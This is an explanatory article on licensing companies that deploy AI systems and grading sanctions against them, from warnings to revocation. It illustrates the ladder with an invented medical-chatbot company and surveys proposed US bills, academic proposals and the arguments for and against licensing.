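# Graduated license sanctions for companies that deploy AI systems

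## What an operating license is and how sanctions on it are graded

An operating license is legal permission that a person or company must have before engaging in an activity. The authority that grants the license can later limit or withdraw it. Physicians need one to treat patients, and banks commonly need one to take deposits. Some legislators and legal scholars want to require licenses for companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company would apply to a regulator before opening its service to users. If the service went wrong, the regulator could respond in steps, starting with a warning and ending, in the worst case, with the loss of the license.

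The proposal mainly concerns deployers, the companies that run AI systems for users or the public, whether or not they built the underlying models. Developers are the companies that build or train the models. One company is often both, but a chain of clinics that offers patients a chatbot running on another company's model is only a deployer.

### License, registration, approval and certification

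Officials use these terms loosely. The arrangements they describe differ in what the law forbids someone to do without one, and in who has to prove what to get one.

Registration is the least demanding level of occupational regulation. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, describes it as simple notification, in which a person gives the state a name, an address and a list of services before starting work. Working unregistered is illegal, but applicants don't have to prove anything about skill or safety.

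To be certified, an applicant must prove competence to the state or a private body. People without certification may legally do the same work, but they may not call themselves "certified." Withdrawing a state certification is therefore a weak sanction because, as the National Governors Association points out, the practitioner keeps the right to practice.

A license restricts both who may use a title and who may do the work. The applicant has to meet a standard before starting and answers to a regulator afterwards. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose applying this to AI. A product or activity would stay unlawful until the firm behind it had shown that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. Under an ordinary prohibition, a regulator has to find a violation and prove it. Licensing shifts the burden of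 proof to the company, so missing evidence counts against it.

A license is not always called a license. In the United States, a "certified nurse aide" cannot lawfully do the job in a federally regulated nursing facility without the certificate, so the governors' guide treats the occupation as licensed. By the same test, an AI "charter" or "permit" is a license if operating without it is unlawful.

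Approval applies to a product, and the law forbids selling it until its maker has shown that it meets the requirements. Medicines are the usual example. The European Union's AI Act works partly this way. According to the European Commission, a provider must put a high-risk system through a "conformity assessment" before placing it on the market, repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and enter the system in a public database. This is a loose form of approval, since only some types of system need an independent assessor. A bank that uses an approved tool to screen job applicants needs no license to do so, but it must follow the instructions, monitor how the system behaves, and put a named person in charge of oversight.

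### Licensing the deployer, the developer or the model

The General Assembly of North Carolina's Senate Bill 963, *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), comes closest to a pure deployer's license. It would require a license from the state's Department of Justice to "operate or distribute" a chatbot that deals substantially with health information. Applicants would have to document the chatbot's architecture, data handling, testing and plans for reducing risk, and show proof of insurance. Licensees would have to demonstrate effectiveness in peer-reviewed controlled trials and in comparison with human experts, undergo a yearly outside audit, and file quarterly reports that include incidents. The bill went to the Senate's rules committee in May 2026. An earlier version with the same core requirement, Senate Bill 624, was already in that committee when *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026)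 described it.

Other proposals target developers. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a congressional bill under which a new federal department would give AI laboratories credentials to work on "advanced" AI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), describes a pause on advanced development until a new agency has rules and a process for reviewing models, so the idea of a permit is partly Wilkins's interpretation. Under both descriptions, the government would control how models are built, and companies that only run finished models would be a secondary concern.

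A license can also cover an individual AI system. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certificate for each system. The authority could suspend or revoke a certificate after a material incident, if it found the evidence inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators updated their thresholds. A company running ten systems could lose one certificate and keep operating the other nine.

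A legislature can combine these. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the country, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need separate federal approval before release. Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority would handle the rest, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. The framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company", so it is unclear how many companies that only deploy AI it would cover.

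### The sanction ladder

A license does not always come with graded penalties. The North Carolina bill would make a license demanding to obtain, but its text includes no explicit power to suspend or revoke one. The state's inspectors could demand corrective actions, and the bill sets a civil penalty of $50,000. The penalty clause covers the rules on inspections and on identifying the chatbot as a machine, but does not mention the ban on operating without a license. The department might fill some of these gaps through its own rules.

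A sanction ladder is a set of penalties ordered from mild to severe, with rules for moving up and down. Boards that license health workers have long used them. The State of Maine's *What types of disciplinary action can the Board take?* runs from a warning through censure, reprimand, a money penalty, extra education, probation and restrictions to suspension and loss of the license. The order in the middle varies from one board to another, and boards can combine rungs. A typical version for a company would look like this:

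| Rung | What it costs the operator | What it does for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A mark on the record, and some embarrassment if the regulator publishes it | Puts the fault on file, so that the next one counts as a repeat |
| Corrective plan | Staff time, outside testing, a deadline | Gets the fault repaired while the service keeps running |
| Fine | Money | Takes back some of the gain from the violation, but leaves the service as it was |
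| Restriction | Income from the users, places or functions that the order closes off | Stops the dangerous part and keeps the rest |
| Probation | Closer monitoring for a set period, with a heavier sanction waiting | Gives early sight of a relapse |
| Suspension | All income from the service, until a date or until proof of correction; some customers never return | Ends the danger for now, and takes away the service too |
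| Revocation | The business itself, unless a new application succeeds | Removes the operator |

Censure, the mildest discipline open to Missouri's nursing board, is a public reprimand that stays in the nurse's file permanently, according to the board's *Compliance Actions*. Restrictions can be quite specific. *Board Action*, from NCSBN, the association of US nursing boards, mentions limits on a nurse's role, setting, activities and hours. Regulators could similarly limit which topics an AI service covers, which people it serves and how many. California's permit rules for driverless cars now allow restrictions of this sort.

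Probation in Missouri can last up to five years. The California Board of Registered Nursing's *Disciplinary Actions and Reinstatements* describes a harsher form, in which the board revokes the license but "stays" the revocation, or puts it on hold, while the nurse works under monitoring. The board has already decided on the heaviest penalty and can still impose it. Actual revocation rarely rules out reinstatement, but reinstatement takes time. Under the North Carolina Medical Board's *Private and Public Board Actions*, a physician cannot get a revoked license back for two years.

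These sanctions, when they work, do so in one or more of three ways. The first is deterrence, in which an operator avoids a violation because it fears the penalty, having either suffered one itself or seen a competitor suffer one. Deterrence depends on operators weighing the penalty against the gain beforehand, and they may decide that the violation is worth it. Malgieri and Pasquale warn that companies treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. The second is incapacitation, which prevents harm by removing the operator's ability to act, whatever its motives. A suspended chatbot gives no bad advice even if its owner is reckless or does not understand the fault, provided that the order actually shuts it off. The third is informing the public, since a published sanction lets patients, business customers and insurers protect themselves. The North Carolina Medical Board posts its disciplinary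 orders on its website partly for this reason.

A fine leaves a company able to keep operating, a restriction limits what it can do, and a suspension stops the licensed activity completely. This is the main argument for having sanctions more severe than fines, but it is a weaker argument for licensing than it looks, because a government can bar people from a market without having licensed them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can bar individuals from serving as directors of publicly traded companies even though directors don't need a license.

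### Notice, hearings, emergency orders and reinstatement

Because a license can be a person's livelihood or a company's whole business, the law sets out how a regulator may take it away. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, the federal Administrative Procedure Act, as published by GovInfo, generally requires it to tell the licensee in writing which facts or conduct might justify the action and to give the licensee an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve" compliance. The word "achieve" gives a licensee who was at fault a chance to correct the problem. The Michigan Legislature's *Administrative Procedures Act of 1969* (1969) provides an opportunity to "show" compliance, which on its face helps a licensee who complied all along more than one who has just corrected the problem.

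If the two sides still disagree, they go to a hearing, where the licensee can contest the facts and the penalty. Many boards also offer a consent order, in which the licensee accepts the discipline and both sides avoid the hearing.

The federal requirements of notice and a second chance do not apply if the licensee acted willfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires an exception. In urgent cases, nursing boards usually use what NCSBN calls a summary suspension, which takes effect before the licensee has a hearing. To protect the licensee, Minnesota law requires the hearing on a nurse's suspension to begin within 30 days of the order.

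Reinstatement eases or lifts a sanction. Minnesota's nursing board may reinstate a license when it judges this warranted, and it may attach any condition that it could have imposed originally. The nurse pays the costs of the proceedings.

### One company on the ladder

Larkfield, an invented company, runs a medical advice chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. Its license lets it answer questions about symptoms and common medicines, and requires it to tell anyone who describes an emergency to call an ambulance. The regulator in this example can impose every sanction in the table.

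In January an inspector finds that the chatbot sometimes recommends a child's dose of a fever medicine without asking what the child weighs. The regulator sends a warning. Larkfield adds a sentence to the model's instructions and considers the matter closed.

In its April incident report, Larkfield lists the same fault in eleven conversations. The regulator now orders a corrective plan. Within 60 days, the software must ask for the weight before it shows any dose, and a pharmacist from outside the company must check 2,000 test conversations. Larkfield finishes a month late and leaves four incidents out of its next report. It pays a fine of $50,000, the figure in the North Carolina bill. That is less than one day's revenue for a company that takes in $30 million a year.

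In September the developer updates the model, and it again gives wrong doses, this time for pregnant women as well. The regulator restricts the license so that Larkfield may not give dosing advice for children or during pregnancy, and puts the company on probation for a year with monthly audits. The rest of the service continues, and most users notice no change. Parents who ask about doses get a pharmacy's phone number.

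The following February, a man tells the chatbot he has chest pain and a numb arm. It suggests rest, and he reaches a hospital several hours late. According to the logs, Larkfield had switched off its emergency filter to make replies faster. The regulator suspends the license that afternoon, and 400,000 people lose the service, many of whom had used it without any trouble. At the hearing 24 days later, Larkfield argues that the filter was off for only nine days and is now back on. The regulator replies that nobody outside the company has tested it, and keeps the suspension in place until somebody does.

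Independent clinicians run the test in May, and the chatbot passes. Larkfield gets its license back, but it must pay for the proceedings, keep the limits on dosing advice for six more months, and serve a new year of probation. If Larkfield had forged the test results, the regulator could have revoked the license. Under a rule like the North Carolina Medical Board's, Larkfield would then have had to wait two years before asking for it back.

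The Larkfield example assumes conditions that favor graduated sanctions. Larkfield reported most of its own failures, the suspension order actually turned the chatbot off, and the regulator knew which company to send it to. People who disagree about licensing AI tend to disagree about whether a real case would go like this.

### Three positions

Some people would require companies to have a license to deploy AI systems. A company would have to prove that its system is fit to run before deploying it, and could lose the license if it failed to keep proving this afterward. Jayapal takes this view in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) and would shut down companies that do not comply.

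Opponents would require no license because they consider entry standards too rigid for this technology. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) rates such standards as even more rigid than mandatory prohibitions.

Other proposals would let companies start without permission but give the government power to stop them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

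They disagree on several questions of fact. Does the threat of losing a license change how companies behave? Do penalties that rise in steps work better than a single heavy one? The regulatory scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite drew such stepped penalties as a pyramid. Do operators who fear for their license hide their failures? Can a government in practice shut down a service that millions of people rely on? If one firm trains the model, another runs the chatbot and a third sells it under its own name, which of them should hold the license, and how easily could that firm evade a sanction?

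## The case for licensing companies that deploy AI

The most developed argument for licensing is Malgieri and Pasquale's case for putting the burden of proof on the company, which they called "unlawfulness by default" in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). Their later article on licensing high-risk AI explains why they put so little trust in enforcement after the fact. AI systems are opaque, so probably only a small share of abuses come to light. Lawsuits take years, and by then the technology has changed. Companies often have far more resources than their regulators. Telling people that a company uses AI doesn't help much either, because people with jobs and families don't have time to check up on thousands of companies.

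Malgieri and Pasquale also think that regulators have been wrong to ask for explanations of decisions instead of justifications. Much of the legal debate has been about explanation, meaning an account of how a system reached its result. For example, a lender might explain that income and home address counted most in refusing a loan. A justification also requires a norm and proof that the decision meets it. The lender would have to show that the address was accurate, relevant and not a proxy for the applicant's ethnicity.

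They take their norms from the data protection principles in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. To get a license, a company would have to prove, besides accuracy and security, that its system:

- has a lawful basis and treats people as they could reasonably expect, without exploiting those in a weak position
- uses only data that it needs for its stated purpose (a hiring tool has no use for an applicant's religion or fertility)
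- leaves people a working way to contest a decision.

The company would publish this justification or a summary of it. Audits and renewals would follow, because a company can promise to meet a standard and then abandon it. Fees would help pay for the regulator. The scheme could begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as deploying systems that affect more than a million people.

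The proposal needs more work before it could become a statute. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that the grounds for denying a license and the resources needed for a first version still need to be worked out. They are also inconsistent about scope, since most of the article covers only high-risk systems but some passages cover all AI. They write mainly about the firms that supply AI systems, but their conclusion puts the burden of proof on "developers, vendors, and users", so a company that only deploys a system would bear it too.

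### New York's licensing bill

The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, a bill in the New York State Assembly, would forbid anyone to operate a "high-risk" AI system in the state without a license from the secretary of state. Its broad definition covers any system that can significantly harm a person's health, finances, liberty, privacy or emotional interests, with examples ranging from medical diagnosis and credit scoring to targeted advertising. A company that connected its product to a licensee's system to gain high-risk capabilities would need its own license. This requirement would probably apply to a chain of clinics that rents a medical model.

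The license looks fairly easy to get. The bill requires applicants to supply names, addresses and a description of the system's known uses, and the secretary could refuse anyone whose "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" did not inspire confidence. These criteria would suit a moneylender better than a company deploying a diagnostic tool. The secretary could ask for more, but the bill does not require test results.

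Keeping the license would be harder. An operator would have to:

- set up an ethics and risk board of at least five people, none of them its officers or directors, which would report every year on risks and incidents
- log every run of the system and keep the logs for ten years
- open its source code to periodic government review
- get consent before changing how the system makes decisions or adding functions, though silence for 30 business days would normally count as approval
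- be able to shut the system down safely and indefinitely.

The bill's disciplinary provisions begin with "binding recommendations." After a code review, the secretary tells the operator what to change, and the operator commits to a plan and a timetable. Fines for noncompliance must be proportionate. The secretary may suspend or revoke the license if the operator has missed a required report, violated any provision, knowingly connected an uncertified outside system, or failed to pay or obey. The secretary may also do so if a fact emerges that would have justified refusing the license.

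Operators would normally get 15 days' notice of a hearing and 30 days to appeal. In an emergency, or merely for "good cause", the secretary could suspend a license for up to 30 days with no notice or hearing. Another clause allows emergency suspension with no fixed time limit if proceedings follow promptly. A company that lost its license could get a new one as soon as the grounds for refusing it no longer applied.

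The bill includes several sanctions of increasing severity but no rules for moving from one to the next. A late annual report and a fatal malfunction are both grounds for revocation, and the secretary decides which sanction fits. The bill does not mention restriction or probation by name.

### Certificates, clinical licenses and an AI law firm

New York's bill would license the operator and require a supplementary license for each further system that it develops. The certificates in *AI Deployment Authorisation* would cover single deployments, and a formula would decide which ones qualify. The paper's author, the engineer Daniel Djan Saparning, would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (whether the system behaves as its users and the rules intend), effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. The rule for approval looks only at the lowest score:

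approve if min(risk, alignment, third-party effects, control, records) ≥ the threshold for that country and use

An accurate system with poor records would therefore fail. A deployment could also receive approval with conditions, such as a human veto or more frequent reassessment. The certificate would carry a digital signature and point to a fixed file of evidence, so nobody could quietly rewrite the file after an accident. If a model update or a run of incidents pushed a score below its threshold, the authority's software would automatically suspend or revoke the certificate. Hospitals, insurers and regulators would see the change in a public log.

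Saparning defines the risk score in his formula as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. He presumably means to reverse the scale. The paper does not score any actual system, and it is hard to see how a number for "third-party effects" could legally justify an automatic suspension.

Medical licensing offers a model for licensing AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a *JAMA Internal Medicine* viewpoint, note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. A generative model can interpret a lab result, suggest a dose and answer a patient's letter, so clearance for one task is a poor fit for it. They propose licensing such systems somewhat as states license clinicians, so that "innovation scales with accountability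 and not ahead of it."

*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how AI systems could be licensed much as doctors are. A system would first pass the equivalent of board examinations and then work under supervision in selected hospitals, as a medical resident does. Its license would list the functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much independence. It would retake updated tests every year. A digital licensing board would hear complaints and could put the system on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke the license. The board would list disciplined models in a public database. Hospitals could also switch a system off locally, as they can withdraw a surgeon's privileges.

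This ladder is fuller than New York's, but the licensee is software. Probation may make a physician more careful by threatening the physician's career, but a model has no career, so the threat has to reach a company. One company may have built a clinical model, another may have fine-tuned it, and a hospital may run it. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for closely supervised uses, and the developer liable for more autonomous ones. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and names two obstacles: defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

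One regulator has already licensed a company whose whole service is AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law to sell an AI assistant that helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the service began with debts of up to £10,000, and its founders were already considering small claims over housing repairs. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work under the SRA's ordinary rules, as Scottish Legal News' *England: First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator* explains.

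Garfield's authorization is the closest example here to a working deployer's license. The SRA authorized a firm, with identifiable professionals who can be disciplined, to provide one kind of service. It did not need a new AI statute or have to license a model. LegalTechTalk's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* quotes the SRA's chief executive, who called the risks "novel" and promised to monitor the firm closely. The case is good evidence that an existing regulator can carry out an entry check on an AI company. However, small debt claims are an undemanding test, and authorizing a firm is much easier than revoking its authorization.

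### What a license adds to a power to stop

Supporters of these schemes make four arguments, about uncompensated harm, information, speed and tailored conditions. A government could address some of these concerns without licensing anyone if it had the power to order a dangerous service to stop.

If a company with $5 million in assets causes $200 million of harm, its victims can recover at most a fortieth of their losses. The owners lose the same $5 million whether the harm is $5 million or $200 million, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives them little reason to guard against the larger disaster. Even full compensation may not be an adequate remedy. Malgieri and Pasquale write that some wrongs are "too serious to be recompensed ex post" (after the event).

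A power to stop does little about this, because the regulator uses it only after some sign of danger, and a large, sudden harm may come first. The argument supports requiring a check before launch, but that check doesn't have to be a license. A legislature could make liability insurance compulsory and leave insurers to examine the operators, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* itself predicts that insurers will do more of the enforcing than regulators. However, insurance policies cap payouts, and insurers struggle to price a risk without a record of losses.

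This argument also fits awkwardly with the plan to start with the biggest companies, which are the most able to pay for the harm they cause. Start-ups are more likely to be unable to cover it. Malgieri and Pasquale recognize that a small company scoring students or sorting people by biometric data could be very dangerous, and they propose adjusting the requirements for small firms without exempting them.

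An entry check also finds only the faults that exist at the time of the check. Larkfield, the invented company with the medical chatbot, switched off its emergency filter long after it got its license. To prevent that, a regulator needs information while the system is operating.

A licensed operator must keep supplying evidence to stay in business. Without that requirement, a regulator may not know that a service exists or what has gone wrong with it. But a legislature could get most of the same documents by requiring companies to register and report. A license mainly changes the consequences of failing to report. Under New York's bill, knowingly making a false statement in a filing is a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in jail. A large company would care far more about losing its license than about the fine, though whether operators actually weigh penalties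 this way is a question for evidence. Legislators could close much of this gap by letting a regulator shut down any registered company that fails to report. The remaining difference is that a licensing authority gets test results before the service has any users.

Speed is the weakest reason for a license. Withdrawing permission can end a harm on the same day, but so can an order to stop. New York's bill, for example, would let the secretary tell the creators of an unregistered system to cut off access while officials review it, even though those creators have no license to suspend. European authorities also have powers over AI systems already on the market.

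Malgieri and Pasquale regard late shutdowns as a problem. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale defend both orders but write that many users suffered emotional distress, so the authority risked harming people whether it acted or not. The evidence for the distress is thin. One of the two news articles they cite is about people upset that Replika had stopped engaging in erotic role-play, which was a change to the product rather than a shutdown. Still, the general worry is reasonable, and it favors testing a service before people come to depend on it. It also implies that revoking a license can harm users, since those who lose a service in its third year are no better off because the operator once had a license.

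A license can affect how a shutdown ends. If the law lets a regulator suspend a license until the operator proves that it has corrected the fault, the service stays off while the correction is in doubt. A stop order with a fixed term may expire before that doubt is resolved. But a legislature could write the same burden of proof into a stop order, so this difference also depends on how the law is drafted.

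The need for a license is clearest when the regulator wants different conditions for different operators. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a study of people who had searched Bing extensively for information about Parkinson's disease. Machine learning detected slight tremors in their mouse movements from months before those searches. Under a licensing scheme, a health care provider could get permission to use such signs for early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against likely patients could not, even if both used the same software.

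A general rule could sort companies into broad classes, such as health care providers and everyone else, but it could not easily set different terms for individual hospitals. One hospital's system might be allowed to read adults' scans without a doctor's signature but need one for children's, while another hospital, with weaker staffing, might need a signature for both. To set terms like these before the service opens, an official has to examine each operator individually and be able to refuse permission, which is effectively licensing.

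Setting individual conditions is also expensive. Malgieri and Pasquale start from the complaint that regulators have too few people to find violations, and those regulators would also have to study a file for every applicant. They propose to cover the cost with fees, as the FDA partly does with fees from drug companies. Money would help, but people who can judge a clinical model are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too.

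### Licenses to train models

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which is aimed mainly at developers, would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar define this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A cabinet-level agency would review other advanced models, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

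In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an earlier framework that would have created an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Licensees would have had to test their models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The framework would have placed these duties on developers, although they resemble a deployer's duties.

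The four arguments apply to deployers to different degrees. Uncompensated harm is a much stronger reason to license the most advanced training than to license deployment, since no court could award damages for the disempowerment of humanity. An ordinary insurance policy might be enough to cover the harm from a debt-collection assistant, and a medical chatbot falls somewhere in between. Information matters for both developers and deployers, because the developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows who uses it and what happened to them.

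Withdrawal works better against deployers. A company can turn off a service that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. New York's bill calls a system whose code has spread this way "uncontained" and makes it a crime to let that happen willfully or negligently. Tailored conditions also belong mainly with deployers, because when a developer trains a general-purpose model, neither it nor the regulator can know whether a customer will use the model to chase unpaid invoices or to advise on a child's dose of fever medicine.

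## The case against licensing

Most critics of AI licensing have written about licenses for developers. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) responds to proposals to let only licensed companies build the most capable models. It points out that a malicious developer would not apply for a license. The regulator would have to look for unlicensed training, for instance by requiring data centers to report customers who use a lot of computing power.

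That search gets harder as training gets cheaper. The cost of training an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, took 384 Nvidia chips and 60 days. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that this cost under $1 million, though the rental rates they quote give a range of about $800,000 to $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes rates near the low end. They conclude that licensing would help for a few years at most, after which too many people could afford to train such models for anyone to police them.

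The premise about falling costs still holds. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump and was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, now uses a version of it. In October he attacked a draft bill that would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he expects the bill to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", presumably because startups will soon be able to afford that much computing.

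Few developers have reached the frontier itself. In June 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten US firms making frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each. Any given level of ability gets cheaper over time, but the best models have kept getting more expensive. A regulator could therefore keep raising its threshold and license only a handful of firms, but models with last year's abilities would then need no license. If the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licensing only delays it.

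Recent events support their remark that enforcement would need unprecedented international cooperation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that a Chinese model beat leading American systems on several benchmarks in July, and no American license would have covered its training.

The enforcement argument against licensing is much weaker for deployers. Someone can train a model in secret, but a company with 400,000 customers has to advertise and send bills, so it can't operate in secret. The difficulty is that there are so many deployers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention thousands of apps running on a single model in 2023, and each could need a file, an examiner and a renewal date.

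Opponents also argue that licensing would leave the market to a few companies, which would create its own risks. A security hole in one model affects every product built on it. Errors also stop being independent. Suppose ten employers each use a different hiring tool, and each tool wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in five. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million, compared with one in five if they all use the same tool.

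A license can be both unenforceable and a threat to competition if honest firms obey it and dishonest ones don't. But the problem of companies sharing the same model already exists without licensing, and a license for deployers would worsen it only by driving out companies that would have used a different one.

### What a regulator would have to measure

Even a regulator that could find every company would need a test to apply. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) compare AI with cars. Crash tests work because engineers know roughly how cars crash. A foundation model, a large general model that others adapt to many tasks, has no typical use to test, and its makers may not know most of its applications when they finish it.

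The obvious measures that regulators could count more easily, such as training compute and number of users, track danger poorly. Small models keep matching larger ones, so a compute threshold would miss some dangerous models. A threshold based on users would miss companies that are not yet well known. Guha and colleagues criticize a 2023 Senate bill that would have licensed only dominant platforms, on the grounds that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. The same objection applies to Malgieri and Pasquale's idea of starting with the largest companies.

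Carpenter (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about copying the FDA's drug approval system, because AI products are hard to define and their harms are so uncertain that nobody can put probabilities on them. Carpenter objects to a simplistic copy, which leaves room for an approval system designed for AI.

Companies usually deploy an AI system for a specific task, so a license can depend on how well the system does that task. For example, a pharmacist can check whether a medical chatbot asks for a child's weight before recommending a dose. This approach fails for general assistants, which are among the most widely used AI services, because companies deploy them for whatever users want.

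Updates cause trouble for narrow systems too. Guha and colleagues ask how large a change has to be before the company must reapply. The FDA has begun to let medical device makers get advance approval for a limited set of later changes, though not for use on a new group of patients. Under New York's bill, a company could wait 30 business days, or six weeks, for consent to a change. A deployer whose rented model changes every month could still be waiting for consent to one change when it had to apply for the next.

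The FDA is also the best evidence on whether a government has the staff for licensing. It approved 221 AI medical devices in 2023, up from 64 in 2018, so an agency can review many narrow AI products and increase its pace. Its drug reviews also got faster, from a median of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018, but researchers suspect that some of the time saved came from accepting less evidence. Even with a ten-month review, a company may have replaced its AI model before the review ends.

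Guha and colleagues doubt that a new agency could hire and keep enough technical people, and they expect it to duplicate the work of regulators that already know their fields. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief, warns of conflicting jurisdictions if Congress creates an AI "super-regulator." These objections are strong against a single federal charter but weak against licensing by existing bodies such as the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which authorized Garfield without the need for a new agency.

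### The capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its regulator or the rules to its own advantage. Licensing is especially vulnerable to capture because existing firms have the expertise that officials need to write an entry standard, and those firms gain whenever a competitor fails to meet it. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher probability that a state licenses health care occupations.

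Large AI companies have asked for entry rules since at least 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to create an agency that would license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities." Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts the request and argues that such a license would not be enough by itself.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside AI labs, and a government power to block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that compliance costs are fixed, so big labs can absorb them, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models"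 inside ordinary businesses.

The point about fixed costs also applies to licenses for deployers, although Amodei's plan is not one. If an application costs $1 million to prepare, it takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue and 20% at a company with $5 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes the same point about staff, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification would require, and a startup does not.

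Amodei had answered the charge in an August post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to slow down the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. In the same post, which The Code archived, Amodei argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect weak people better than mobs do.

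Exemptions address the complaint about costs but leave gaps in protection. Safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Malgieri and Pasquale propose adjusting the requirements for small firms as a compromise. This would help, though some tests cost the same regardless of the firm's size.

Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. This shows that entry rules need not eliminate competition when they are cheap to satisfy. The North Carolina bill would require peer-reviewed controlled trials, which would cost a startup far more than a kitchen inspection costs a café. Medicines are at the other extreme. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new one to market, but that figure includes all the research, so it overstates the cost of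 licensing itself.

Companies can also use capture to keep rules out. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies influence governments and found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the narratives most often used to rationalize capture. Sacks invests in AI and Amodei sells it, so both have money at stake. Their motives don't settle the question, because an expensive license would keep small firms out even if every large firm had opposed it.

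### What licensing did in other occupations

Opponents of licensing rely on decades of economic research on entry rules in ordinary occupations. Licenses restrict who may work, which reduces supply and tends to raise prices. Guha and colleagues summarize a 2015 White House report which found that licensing lowers employment in the licensed occupations and lowers the wages of unlicensed workers compared with similar people who hold a license. Other studies they cite find that consumers get less value for what they pay and that workers find it harder to change jobs. The findings on the pay and employment of licensed workers themselves are mixed.

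Those costs might be justified if licensing raised quality. Guha and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Quality improved when governments introduced licensing in previously unregulated parts of health care, and the evidence includes a study of early midwifery laws and maternal deaths. But making an existing license more demanding seems to bring diminishing returns. Their sources for this include a study of the rule that US accountants need 150 hours of college credit.

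Companies that deploy AI today are more like the early midwives than the accountants, since few of them face any entry standard. The evidence therefore gives some support to a basic license for risky uses, and much less to a very demanding one. It also applies imperfectly to AI. A plumber can do only so many jobs in a week, so fewer plumbers means a shortage, but one licensed chatbot can serve everybody who wants it. If AI licensing raised prices, it would probably be by protecting the licensed firms from competition.

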